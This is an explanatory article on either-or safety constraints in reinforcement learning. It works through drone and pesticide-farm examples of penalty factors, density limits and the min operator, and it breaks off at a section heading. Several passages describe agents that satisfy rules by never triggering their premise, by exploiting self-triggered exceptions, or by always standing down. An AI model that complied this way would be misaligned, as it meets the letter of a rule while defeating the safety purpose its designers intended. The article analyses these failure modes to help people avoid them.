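# Either-or safety constraints in reinforcement learning, and how the min operator can mislead an agent

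## What is an either-or safety constraint, and how do agents learn under constraints?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. To keep the agent safe, engineers usually add constraints, such as a cap on its speed or on the time it spends in some area. Most methods assume that all the constraints must hold at once. An either-or (disjunctive) constraint is looser, because the agent only has to meet one of several conditions.

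Suppose a drone can fly at any speed from 2 to 12 metres per second. Its route crosses a zone where it must fly either at 1 m/s or less, slowly enough to stop for anything in its way, or at 10 m/s or more, fast enough to leave before anything gets there. The drone cannot fly slowly enough for the first option, so it can obey the rule only by flying at 10 m/s or more. A person could work this out by comparing the rule with the drone's specification, but a learning agent has to learn it by trial, from how its flying changes a number that training tries to reduce. The difficulty is in expressing the either-or rule as that number.

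Either-or rules are common, and the simplest come from geometry. Lu and Tian (2026) point out in *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* that a flight path's safety cost has several separate low points, because a drone can go around an obstacle to the left or to the right but can't fly through the middle. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2025), a paper on steering very large groups of robots, describes the safe area around a flat-sided obstacle as a list of half-spaces, one per side. A robot is safe if it lies in at least one of them, so a four-sided obstacle yields four conditions joined by "or".

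If-then rules have the same either-or form, since "if P then Q" is equivalent to "not P, or Q". Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) use this standard definition in *SafeDiSTL*. Fallback duties, which take effect once someone has broken a first duty, have roughly the same form. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to ensure that an order goes out. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies duties of this kind in legislation, such as Article 20 of the Act.

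One common way to encode "or" is the min operator, which keeps only the smallest violation among the conditions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues warn that it can mislead an agent in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents an algorithm named Situational-Constrained Reinforcement Learning (SCRL). They write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first work to address such constraints within constrained reinforcement learning. The claim is limited to that field, since researchers in formal verification had long been combining requirements on a policy with "and" and "or". For example, *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) examines whether any strategy satisfies a given combination.

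### The learning problem

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment; for the drone, that is its position and speed. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as accelerating. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and in general it gives each action a probability. Training changes only the policy, not the environment or the rules.

The rewards along a run add up to a return. Since chance plays a part, researchers compare policies by their expected return,

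J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. States, actions, rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together form a Markov decision process.

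A *constrained* Markov decision process has a second number at each step, a cost, which adds up in the same way to an expected cost C(π). The task, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set it out, is then to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. If there are several costs, each has its own limit, and the policy has to respect every one of them.

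The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it even if individual flights do not. A drone that crosses the zone at 12 m/s on half its flights and at 8 m/s on the other half averages 10 m/s, which meets the fast condition even though the slower flights break it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists stricter versions, the strictest of which requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability one. It attributes the popularity of the average version to convenience, because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return and the same learning methods handle both. The examples from here on avoid this issue by assuming that each of the drone's policies holds one steady speed.

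### Turning a limit into a penalty

The obvious way to make an agent respect a limit is to subtract a weighted safety penalty from its reward, but a fixed weight is hard to choose. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) explain in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that no simple relation links the weight to the resulting level of safety, and that the right weight also depends on the reward. If the weight is too large, the agent may end up safe only because it never reaches its goal.

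The usual answer is to let the weight adjust itself during training. This adjustable weight is the *penalty factor*, which mathematicians know as a Lagrange multiplier. One round goes like this:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Measure the violation, which is the average cost minus the limit. Zero or less means that the policy meets the constraint.
3. Set the new penalty factor to max(0, old factor + step size × violation).
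4. Subtract the penalty, factor times cost, from the reward.
5. Retrain the policy on the reduced reward, and start again.

The engineer picks the step size, which is a positive number. The max(0, …) keeps the factor from going negative, because a negative factor would reward the agent for incurring costs. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the factor as the price of violating the constraint. It rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it.

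Suppose that on another stretch of the route an ordinary rule caps the drone's speed at 4 m/s. Let the return from flying that stretch at speed v be 8v − v²/2, so that, left alone, the drone does best at 8 m/s. (Faster flight saves time, but above 8 m/s the extra battery use outweighs the gain.) With a penalty factor λ on speed, the drone maximises 8v − v²/2 − λv, and a little calculus puts the best speed at 8 − λ. Start with a factor of 0 and a step size of 0.5:

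| Round | Factor at start | Speed of the trained policy | Violation | New factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 m/s | 4 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 m/s | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 m/s | 1 | 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 |

The next policy flies at 4.5 m/s, and each further round halves the remaining excess. The factor settles at 4. At that value, a small increase in speed would raise the return and the penalty by the same amount, so the drone gains nothing by exceeding the limit.

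A larger step size can make the updates oscillate. With 1.5 instead of 0.5, the factor goes from 0 to 6, then 3, then 4.5, while the speed goes from 8 m/s to 2, then 5, then 3.5. The oscillations die out in this toy case, but in real training they are a problem that researchers are still working on. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the training loop as a control system and adapts a controller from engineering to damp them. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) follows an older precaution, which is to update the policy quickly and the factor slowly, so that the policy has mostly adapted to the current factor before it changes again. Zheng and colleagues call the update an idealised template. Practical algorithms use sampled estimates and often change the schedule or the objective.

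### Density

Speed is easy to picture, but the rules in the SCRL study concern how much of something each region receives. The quantity behind them is *density*, which Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, made the direct object of constraints. The density of a state is the expected number of times the agent visits it, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s) = P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …

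Densities are not probabilities, so they need not sum to one. With γ = 0.9, they sum to 10 over an endless run. If an agent is certain to be in a region for the first three steps and never afterwards, that region has a density of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Qin and colleagues allow a lower and an upper limit on the density of every state. In their example of electric vehicles in Manhattan, each charging station can take only so many cars, so the vehicle density there has an upper limit.

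Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent hands out its resource at a constant rate as it moves, like a spraying drone, so the time it spends over a region measures how much that region receives. Their experiments use finite runs, so they add up the time without discounting it. Every basic condition in their framework is linear. It multiplies the density of each region by a coefficient, adds the results, and requires the total to be at most some number b. "Region 2 receives at most 300 units" becomes ρ₂ ≤ 300, and "Region 3 receives at least 800 units" becomes −ρ₃ ≤ −800. The violation is the left side minus the right, so if region 3 has received 650 units, the second condition has a violation of 150. One of the study's pesticide tasks joins these two conditions with an "or".

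A condition on totals has one penalty factor, but the agent collects its reward state by state, so the penalty has to be applied in the right states. Zhang and colleagues multiply the factor by a weight for each state. The weight is the sum of the coefficients of the regions the agent is serving there, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. They subtract the product, called the *penalty term*, from the reward in that state. For example, suppose the fairness condition is that region i should receive no more than region j, or ρᵢ − ρⱼ ≤ 0, and the factor is 6. Serving only i has a weight of ½, so the penalty term is 3 and lowers the reward by 3 per step. Serving only j has a weight of −½, so the penalty term is −3 and raises the reward by 3. A penalty term can therefore be a bonus, which makes sense here because giving more to j is one way to repair the imbalance.

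Zhang and colleagues show in their appendix that a single linear density condition is equivalent to an ordinary expected-cost constraint, with the coefficients as costs and b as the limit. Known convergence results therefore apply, so with a small enough step size and under standard assumptions, training converges to a policy that meets the condition. Their proof does not extend to two such conditions joined by "or".

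### "And", "or", and conditions out of reach

When "and" joins the conditions, a policy has to lie in the overlap of the sets they allow, so adding a condition can only shrink the choice of policies. With "or", a policy needs to lie in at least one of the sets, and adding a condition can only widen the choice. In the drone's zone, "or" leaves the speeds from 10 to 12 m/s, while "and" would leave none, since no speed is both below 1 and above 10 m/s.

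An either-or constraint can permit separate regions of behavior. A more agile drone that could also hover would have two permitted speed ranges, 0 to 1 m/s and 10 to 12 m/s, with a wide forbidden gap between them. Standard training changes the policy in small steps, each in the direction that looks best at the time, and no sequence of small steps leads from one range to the other without breaking the constraint on the way. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods, which take such steps, do not work for either-or constraints because the permitted regions are disconnected. The original drone's permitted speeds form a single unbroken range, and its trouble comes instead from the condition it can never meet.

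A condition is *feasible* if some policy available to the agent meets it, and *infeasible* if none does. Feasibility therefore doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. A drone flying at 6 m/s violates both of the zone's conditions, yet one of them is feasible. The standard theory mostly assumes feasibility. Kushwaha and colleagues, for instance, assume that at least one policy satisfies all the constraints. A single infeasible condition makes an "and" rule impossible to satisfy, but an "or" rule is impossible only if every condition is infeasible. Logically, the drone's slow condition, which is infeasible, could be deleted without changing which of the available policies satisfy the rule.

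A condition that cannot be met can still disrupt training. When we apply the penalty method to the slow condition alone, with the same return formula and a step size of 0.5, the speed falls from 8 m/s to 4.5, then to 2.75, then to 2, which is the drone's minimum. The violation then stays at 1, so the factor grows by 0.5 in every remaining round of training. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves more generally that the update drives the multiplier to infinity when no feasible solution exists. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the multiplier on an unsatisfied constraint kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed, and that normalising the multipliers prevented the collapse.

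An engineer can at least notice a runaway factor after many rounds, but can't detect the problem from a single measurement of the violation. At 2 m/s, the drone is 1 m/s away from the slow condition and 8 m/s away from the fast one, and the engineer can't tell from these numbers which distance the drone can close.

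## What can be lost when a rule in words becomes an either-or constraint?

Someone has to translate a rule from words into conditions before training can reduce violations of it. For if-then rules, this translation looks mechanical. Under the farm rule in the SCRL study, for example, if region 2 receives more than 300 units of pesticide, region 3 must receive at least 800. Here P stands for the "if" part (the premise) and Q for the "then" part.

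| Units to regions 2 and 3 | P: region 2 over 300 | Q: region 3 at least 800 | If P then Q | Not P, or Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 900 | true | true | true | true |
| 400 and 500 | true | false | false | false |
| 200 and 900 | false | true | true | true |
| 200 and 500 | false | false | true | true |

The last two columns match in every row, so Zhang and colleagues can rewrite the rule as "region 2 gets at most 300, or region 3 gets at least 800" without changing which policies comply.

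Rewriting an if-then rule as an either-or constraint is logically valid, but people usually mean more by "if" than its truth table captures. "If region 2 gets more than 300, region 3 must get at least 800" and "If region 3 gets less than 800, region 2 must get no more than 300" both become "region 2 gets no more than 300, or region 3 gets at least 800." The constraint doesn't show which part was the condition and which was the requirement.

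### Complying by keeping the premise false

A controller that never runs the pump obeys the rule "if the pump runs, the valve must be open". Whether that is acceptable depends on why the rule exists. If the danger is pressure building up behind a closed valve, an idle pump is as safe as an open valve. But if the pump cools a machine, the designer assumed it would run, and a controller that leaves it off obeys the rule without cooling the machine. The designer can fix this by adding the missing requirement, for example that the pump must run for an hour a day.

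One of Zhang and colleagues' rules has this gap. In their medical scenario, if the low-demand regions together receive more than 800 units, the high-demand regions must receive at least 1,200. The stated aim is to put high-demand regions first when supplies are short, but the rule still allows 700 units to go to the low-demand regions and none to the high-demand regions.

This problem is well known in reactive synthesis, where a tool builds a controller directly from a logical specification. These specifications often have the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system delivers its guarantee". Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that such tools regularly produce controllers that make the assumption false. In their example, two robots share a maze of six cells. The first has to keep visiting two of the corners, on the assumption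 that the second will keep visiting the other two and so will always clear the passage eventually. A tool called slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot can move into a corner the second needs and stay there forever. The second robot then can't finish its rounds, so the assumption fails and the first robot no longer has to keep visiting its own corners.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that the second robot must always still be able to finish its rounds. They show that no condition on individual runs can express this, because it concerns what could still happen as well as what does happen. Adding another condition on individual runs would therefore not have closed the loophole. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a more permissive standard called "best effort", under which a system may force the assumption to fail only if no other system that delivers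 the guarantee could have kept the assumption possible to satisfy.

Learning agents can also obey a conditional rule by never triggering it, without any intent to cheat. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds, including FrozenLake, where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added the rule that an agent that enters an activation square must later visit a reset square. Two eight-move routes reach the goal and obey this rule, one by visiting the activation square and then the reset square, and the other by avoiding the activation square. In a taxi task, an agent that entered a maintenance-warning state had to visit a maintenance location. Every trained policy avoided the warning, so the results don't show whether any of the taxis would have gone for maintenance after one.

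On FrozenLake, when the agent received a reward only at the end, for satisfying the whole specification, the reset duty was idle more often than in comparable policies, by 23.7 percentage points on average. When the reward also graded the agent's progress toward satisfying the specification, the duty was idle 16.5 points less often. This result comes from one small map, but it suggests that the training reward can affect which half of an either-or rule an agent relies on.

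Bacchiani's test for an idle duty carries over easily to either-or constraints. The test is to treat the duty as impossible to fulfil and check whether the run would still obey the rule. On the farm, a policy that gives region 2 only 200 units still complies when the condition on region 3 is struck out, so its compliance did not depend on the duty to region 3. Bacchiani recommends preferring policies that exercise the duty and adding tests that force the trigger to occur. This is sensible where the trigger may occur in use whatever the agent does, but there is little point in forcing a pump to run if leaving it off is an acceptable way to be safe.

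A clean safety record doesn't show whether a planner is too cautious. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) study a planner that can always stand down from a mission without breaking a limit. To show with 95% confidence that a cautious plan breaks a limit in at most 5% of missions, the planner needs at least 59 trials without a violation. If it is penalized whenever it approaches a risky option, it may never complete those trials. It then stands down every time, and its violation record looks the same as that of a planner with no acceptable plan.

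Rules with exceptions can make matters worse, because the agent may profit from triggering the exception. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to adopting a dog during a COVID-19 lockdown to be allowed outside. In one example, a Pac-Man agent must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent benefits from seeking out orange ones.

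Alcaraz judges such cases by how the exception came about. The agent may use an exception that outside causes triggered, or one that it triggered itself while pursuing another goal it could not otherwise have reached. Even then, it should take a fully compliant route if there is one. A plain "or" can't capture these distinctions because it depends only on whether a condition holds, not on who caused it. Alcaraz's simplest remedy is therefore to have the agent first minimise violations, then minimise non-compliance under exceptions it caused itself, and only then maximise reward.

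### When "cannot" becomes "does not"

Zhang and colleagues also have a priority rule for the farm: if regions 1, 3 and 4 cannot receive 300 units each, ensure equal shares between two crops. Their formula amounts to

(ρ₁ ≥ 300 and ρ₃ ≥ 300 and ρ₄ ≥ 300) or ρ₁ + ρ₄ = ρ₃.

(Their description in words puts one crop in region 4 and the other in regions 1 and 3, which would give ρ₁ + ρ₃ = ρ₄ instead. The difference doesn't affect the argument, so the examples below follow the formula.)

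If the drone delivers 100 units each to regions 1 and 4, and 200 to region 3, the shares are equal and the constraint holds, although no region has enough. Delivering nothing to all three regions would also count as equal. Adequate supply was possible on this farm, since Zhang and colleagues' trained agent achieved it. But the constraint does not require it, and the reward in these experiments favours using less pesticide.

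"Cannot" means that adequate supply is infeasible, while "does not" describes only the policy the agent is following. The either-or form contains only the second claim, and the two versions of the rule come apart when adequate supply is feasible:

| Adequate supply is | The policy delivers | Rule in words | "Adequate or equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| feasible | adequate supply | complies | complies |
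| feasible | only equal shares | **breaks the rule** | **complies** |
| feasible | neither | breaks the rule | breaks the rule |
| infeasible | equal shares | complies | complies |
| infeasible | neither | breaks the rule | breaks the rule |

The third column assumes that adequate supply is the first duty, as the task's name suggests. Read literally, the sentence requires nothing when adequate supply is possible.

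An either-or constraint is too loose to preserve the order between the two duties, but imposing both duties as constraints would be too strict. The agent would have to satisfy both "ensure adequate supply" and "if supply is not adequate, ensure equal shares". If A is adequate supply and B is equal shares, this is A and (A or B), which is equivalent to A alone. Equal shares would no longer be a fallback, and if A were infeasible, no policy would comply.

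Work on norms in reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with fallback duties. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) considers this same pair of duties and leaves open whether an agent can learn to handle them without further help from a supervising program that reasons about norms. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* does offer a way to check the fallback separately. In that paper, the agent's first duty was to reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.7. The researchers forced it off course and then verified that, from its new position, it had a duty to return to the start with probability at least 0.6.

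An either-or constraint needs some kind of ranking to keep the rule's order of preference. Brewka's *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction* introduced a connective meaning "if possible A, but if A is not possible then at least B". *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) turns this connective into a score for planning. With two goals, a run scores 1/3 if it achieves A, 2/3 if it achieves only B and 1 if it achieves neither, and the planner minimises the expected score. A plain "or" would give the same score for achieving A as for achieving only B.

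The ranking is less strict when outcomes depend on chance. A policy that achieves A on 60% of runs and nothing on the rest has an expected score of 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6. Lower scores are better, so this policy beats one that achieves B every time and scores 0.67. The planner would therefore try for adequate supply, even though this leaves the farm with neither option on 40% of runs. Whoever wrote the farm rule may or may not have wanted that.

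Weights are another way to rank outcomes. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) uses them to encode both priorities and fallback duties. Suppose inadequate supply carries a penalty of 5 points, and failing to share equally in that case adds 1 more. Adequate supply then has a penalty of 0, inadequate supply shared equally has 5, and inadequate supply shared unequally has 6. Any positive weights would produce this order, but their sizes matter when the agent has to compare risks.

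Some rules don't rank their options, so turning them into an either-or constraint loses no ranking. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2022) replaces two goals with their disjunction because the user is indifferent between them. Indifference is a reasonable test for the farm rule too, and the rule fails it because "if adequate supply cannot be met" makes one option a fallback.

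Even with a ranked rule, a learner still needs a way to determine when A is out of reach. Li and colleagues mention an earlier planning algorithm that works down a list of tasks in order of priority until it finds a policy. A planner with a full model of the environment can sometimes prove that no policy achieves a goal, but a learning agent usually has to judge from its failed attempts alone.

### Does "or" apply to averages or to episodes?

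Suppose an either-or constraint requires at least one of two costs to be 10 or less. In every episode (one complete run), policy A has costs of 0 and 100, and policy B has costs of 100 and 0. Both policies comply. If the agent instead tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between A and B, every episode still has one cost of zero, but both costs average 50, which is over the limit.

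The disagreement comes from the order of averaging and taking the minimum. Averaging each cost over episodes and then taking the smaller average gives min(E[C₁], E[C₂]) = 50. Taking the smaller cost in each episode and then averaging gives E[min(C₁, C₂)] = 0. The second number can never exceed the first, because the smaller cost in each episode is at most C₁ and at most C₂, so its average is at most the average of either one.

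Conversely, a policy can comply on average but break the rule in some episodes, as with the drone whose flights at 8 and 12 m/s averaged 10. Suppose policy C has costs of 0 and 100 in half its episodes, and 20 and 100 in the other half. Its first cost averages exactly 10, so it complies on average, but half its episodes break both conditions.

| Policy | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums | Episodes that meet a condition |
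|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between A and B | 50 | 0 | all |
| C | 10 | 10 | half |

Policy C passes even when the minimum comes first, so to protect every episode, the rule has to say "every episode".

If a rule joins its limits on average cost with "and", any random mixture of two compliant policies also complies. This is not guaranteed when the rule uses "or", so mixing two compliant policies can break it. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* that in their setting, where a constraint must hold with a given probability, there is always an optimal policy that mixes two simpler ones. This policy may choose randomly between a safer policy and a more effective one at the start, then follow the chosen policy forever.

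In SCRL, the conditions on either side of the "or" apply to expected density, so they limit averages over many runs. A drone could give region 2 nothing on half its runs and 600 units on the other half, and never spray region 3. Region 2 would average 300 units, so the drone would obey the farm rule, even though on half its runs region 2 would get twice the threshold and region 3 would get nothing.

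The right reading depends on who bears the consequences. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several returns, researchers call the two orders of operation *scalarised expected returns* (average, then apply the rule) and *expected scalarised returns* (apply the rule to each episode, then average). *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends the first if the user benefits from many runs of a policy and the second if the benefit comes from a single run. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of medical treatment, where each patient gets only one episode, so a good average over other patients doesn't help them. On the farm, averaging first makes sense if the concern is total pesticide over many sprayings, and applying the rule to each run makes sense if one heavy dose can do the damage.

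According to *AETDICE* (2026), the functions that researchers apply to averages are typically concave, which promotes balanced performance across the objectives. An either-or constraint tends to do the opposite. An excellent result on one condition satisfies it, however bad the other result is, but two mediocre results may not. This is why the coin toss fails when judged on averages.

The episode reading is harder to train for. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that many methods can't handle it because they rely on splitting the objective into an immediate part and a future part, and a nonlinear function such as the minimum can't be split that way. Whether the agent can add to the second cost without violating the constraint depends on how much of the first it has already accumulated, so it must track both totals. In Zhang and colleagues'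 experiments, the state contains the drone's position and motion but not the amount each region has received so far.

A probabilistic logic can at least make the choice explicit. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses one that attaches a probability to a statement about runs. In "with probability at least 0.9, the agent reaches X or Y", the "or" applies within each run. In "with probability at least 0.9 it reaches X, or with probability at least 0.9 it reaches Y", the "or" joins two claims about the policy. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between X and Y, and always reaches the one it chose, satisfies the first statement but not the second.

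Averages can also hide differences between situations. Bagci and colleagues describe a plan that never breaks a limit in context A but breaks it in 10% of missions in context B. If the contexts are equally common, the average is 5%, exactly the allowed level. Applying the limit separately to each context rules the plan out in B, where the planner has to stand down, and the average reward falls from 0.80 to 0.55. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) go further and limit the expected future cost from every state the policy can reach, so the limit applies fully even in rare situations. If "or" applied separately to each state, an agent could rely on one condition in some states and on the other elsewhere.

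### Compound rules

SCRL takes its rules as a list of two-way clauses, all of which must hold. The priority rule doesn't start out in that form, because it has three conditions on one side of the "or" and an equation on the other. Write A₁, A₃ and A₄ for the three supply conditions, and split the equation into two inequalities, E₁ (ρ₁ + ρ₄ ≤ ρ₃) and E₂ (ρ₁ + ρ₄ ≥ ρ₃). The rule is then

(A₁ and A₃ and A₄) or (E₁ and E₂).

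To turn this into a list, pair every condition on the left with every condition on the right:

(A₁ or E₁) and (A₁ or E₂) and (A₃ or E₁) and (A₃ or E₂) and (A₄ or E₁) and (A₄ or E₂).

The logic is unchanged. If region 1 is short of pesticide, A₁ is false, so the first two clauses hold only if E₁ and E₂ are both true, which means the shares must be equal. The same goes for regions 3 and 4. If no region is short, all six clauses hold whatever the shares are.

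The number of clauses can grow quickly. A rule with four options of three conditions each becomes 3⁴ = 81 clauses, each with four alternatives. The clauses also no longer show which conditions belonged together, so an algorithm that chooses a condition separately for each clause may work toward adequate supply in one and equal shares in another. Testing each clause separately can also overstate how often the whole rule holds. If each of six clauses holds in 95% of episodes, the whole rule may hold in as few as 70%, because the failures can all fall in different episodes.

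## Why not add the penalties, and what does the min operator do instead?

An either-or constraint has one violation per condition, but training requires a single number. When an agent has several constraints, the standard method adds the violations. Paternain and colleagues, for example, give each constraint its own term in the objective and add the terms. The sum is wrong for an either-or constraint because it reaches zero only when the policy meets every condition, even though meeting one is enough.

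### Adding penalties encodes "and"

Flooring each violation at zero means that a condition the policy meets with room to spare counts as 0 rather than as a negative number. Nonnegative numbers add up to zero only if each of them is zero, so the sum of the floored violations is zero exactly when the policy meets all the conditions, which is what "and" means.

Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues (2019) use this fact in *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* to reduce the number of constraints. They train neural networks to label text under rules such as "a word labelled as an organisation must be a noun or a preposition", and each rule has to hold on every training example. With K rules and m examples, that would make mK constraints. For each rule, they floor the violation on each example at zero and add up the results, which leaves one constraint per rule.

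Without the floor, a surplus on one condition can hide a shortfall on another. If the farm drone gives nothing to region 2 and 650 units to region 3, the raw violations are −300 and 150. Their sum, −150, looks like compliance with both conditions, although region 3 is 150 units short.

For the drone that must cross its zone at 1 m/s or less, or at 10 m/s or more, the floored violations are:

| Speed | Above the slow limit | Below the fast limit | Sum | Smallest |
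|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 m/s | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 m/s | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 m/s | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The sum stays at 9 from 2 to 10 m/s, because each extra metre per second adds as much to one violation as it removes from the other. A drone that obeys the rule at 10 m/s therefore gets the same score as one that breaks it at 6 m/s, and a drone at 12 m/s scores worse than both, even though it also obeys the rule.

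Giving each condition its own adjustable penalty factor doesn't help. Suppose the return is 8v − v²/2, as before, and the step size is 0.5. The drone starts at 8 m/s, where the violations are 7 and 2, so the factors become 3.5 and 1. The first factor pushes the drone to slow down and the second to speed up, which leaves a net push of 2.5 toward slower flight and makes 5.5 m/s the best speed. At that speed both violations are 4.5, so both factors grow by 2.25 in every later round and the difference between them stays at 2.5. The drone therefore keeps flying at 5.5 m/s, halfway between the two limits, and breaks both conditions for the rest of training.

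Adding penalties is still right for separate rules that must all hold. When a task has several either-or constraints, Zhang and colleagues compute one penalty term for each constraint and add the terms.

### What "or" does to the allowed policies

We can plot each farm policy as a point, with region 2's pesticide on the horizontal axis and region 3's on the vertical axis. The cap on region 2 allows everything to the left of 300, and the minimum for region 3 allows everything above 800. An either-or constraint allows any point in at least one of these areas, so it forbids only the block at the bottom right, where region 2 gets more than 300 and region 3 gets less than 800. Requiring both constraints would allow only the overlap at the top left.

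Mixing two compliant policies can break the rule, as the earlier coin toss did, because a straight line between two allowed points can pass through the forbidden block in the picture. For example, (200, 0) and (1,000, 800) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (600, 400), is not.

For linear conditions on density, the disconnected regions that Zhang and colleagues describe arise only when no policy can meet both conditions. Otherwise the two allowed regions touch and form a single region. The farm rule has a milder problem, which is that its allowed set is not *convex*. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and the usual guarantee for penalty factors depends on this property.

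That guarantee concerns the *duality gap*. Suppose the agent maximizes its return minus a fixed penalty factor times the violation. The maximum is never lower than the best return of any compliant policy, because a compliant policy has a violation of zero or less and so isn't penalized. Each factor therefore gives an upper bound on the return of a compliant policy. On the stretch where the drone had to stay under 4 m/s, factors of 0, 2, 3 and 4 give bounds of 32, 26, 24.5 and 24. Flying at 4 m/s also returns 24, so the lowest bound equals the true optimum and the gap between them is zero. When a gap remains, the penalized problem differs somewhat from the one the engineer posed, even with the best factor.

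Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for ordinary constrained problems, provided the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. They describe a policy by its occupation measure, which is a scaled density over pairs of states and actions. Expected return and expected costs are linear in this measure, and the set of all occupation measures is convex. So for any two policies and any weighting, there is a third policy whose return and costs are the weighted averages of theirs. If the two policies each meet their own limits, the third meets the weighted average of those limits. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limits, and this concavity, together with the existence of a policy with room to spare, rules out a gap. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained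 MDPs* (2026) describes the same structure as a concave maximisation over a convex set with linear constraints.

With "or", the set of occupation measures is still convex, and each individual condition is still linear. But a mix of two compliant policies may not comply, as the point at 600 and 400 shows.

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the limit applies to the highest cost in a run rather than the total. Such a limit isn't linear in the occupation measure either, and the paper shows that a gap can appear even with only two states. It concludes that a method that adjusts penalty factors has no general guarantee of finding the best policy under such a limit. This result doesn't cover either-or constraints. Without convexity, the usual proof no longer rules out a gap in an either-or problem,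 but that doesn't mean every such problem has one.

### The min operator

The min operator replaces the sum with the smallest floored violation. For n conditions, write vₖ for the violation of condition k, floored at zero. The encoding is

min(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ),

and it is zero exactly when the policy meets at least one condition. The proof takes two steps:

- If the policy meets condition k, then vₖ = 0. None of the other numbers can be below zero, so the minimum is 0.
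- If the minimum is 0, then one of the numbers in the list is 0, because the minimum of a finite list is always a member of it. The policy meets that condition.

The minimum of the penalties is zero whenever the agent complies with the either-or constraint and positive whenever it doesn't. In the drone's table, the last column is zero at 10 and 12 m/s and positive at the two illegal speeds.

Training also depends on the values above zero, which the proof doesn't cover. The minimum equals the smallest violation, so small changes in the others don't affect it. Below 5.5 m/s the drone can reduce the minimum only by slowing down, and above 5.5 m/s only by speeding up. The value is 1 at 2 m/s and 4 at 6 m/s, so the min operator can mislead the drone into slowing to 2 m/s, even though it can't fly any slower to reach zero.

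Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how events unfold over time, does the same thing with the sign reversed. Its graded score, called *robustness*, is positive when a formula holds and negative when it fails. For "region 2 gets at most 300", the robustness is 300 minus the amount delivered, which is the violation times −1. The robustness of "A or B" is the larger of the two scores. If region 2 gets 400 units and region 3 gets 650, the violations are 100 and 150, with a minimum of 100, and the robustness scores are −100 and −150, with a maximum of −100. In general, max(−a, −b) = −min(a, b), so maximising robustness is the same task as minimising the smallest raw violation.

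The two conventions differ in two small ways. Robustness is not cut off at zero, so an agent can keep raising its score after it has satisfied the rule. A robustness of exactly zero does not determine whether the formula holds, whereas a violation of zero counts as compliance.

### Earlier uses

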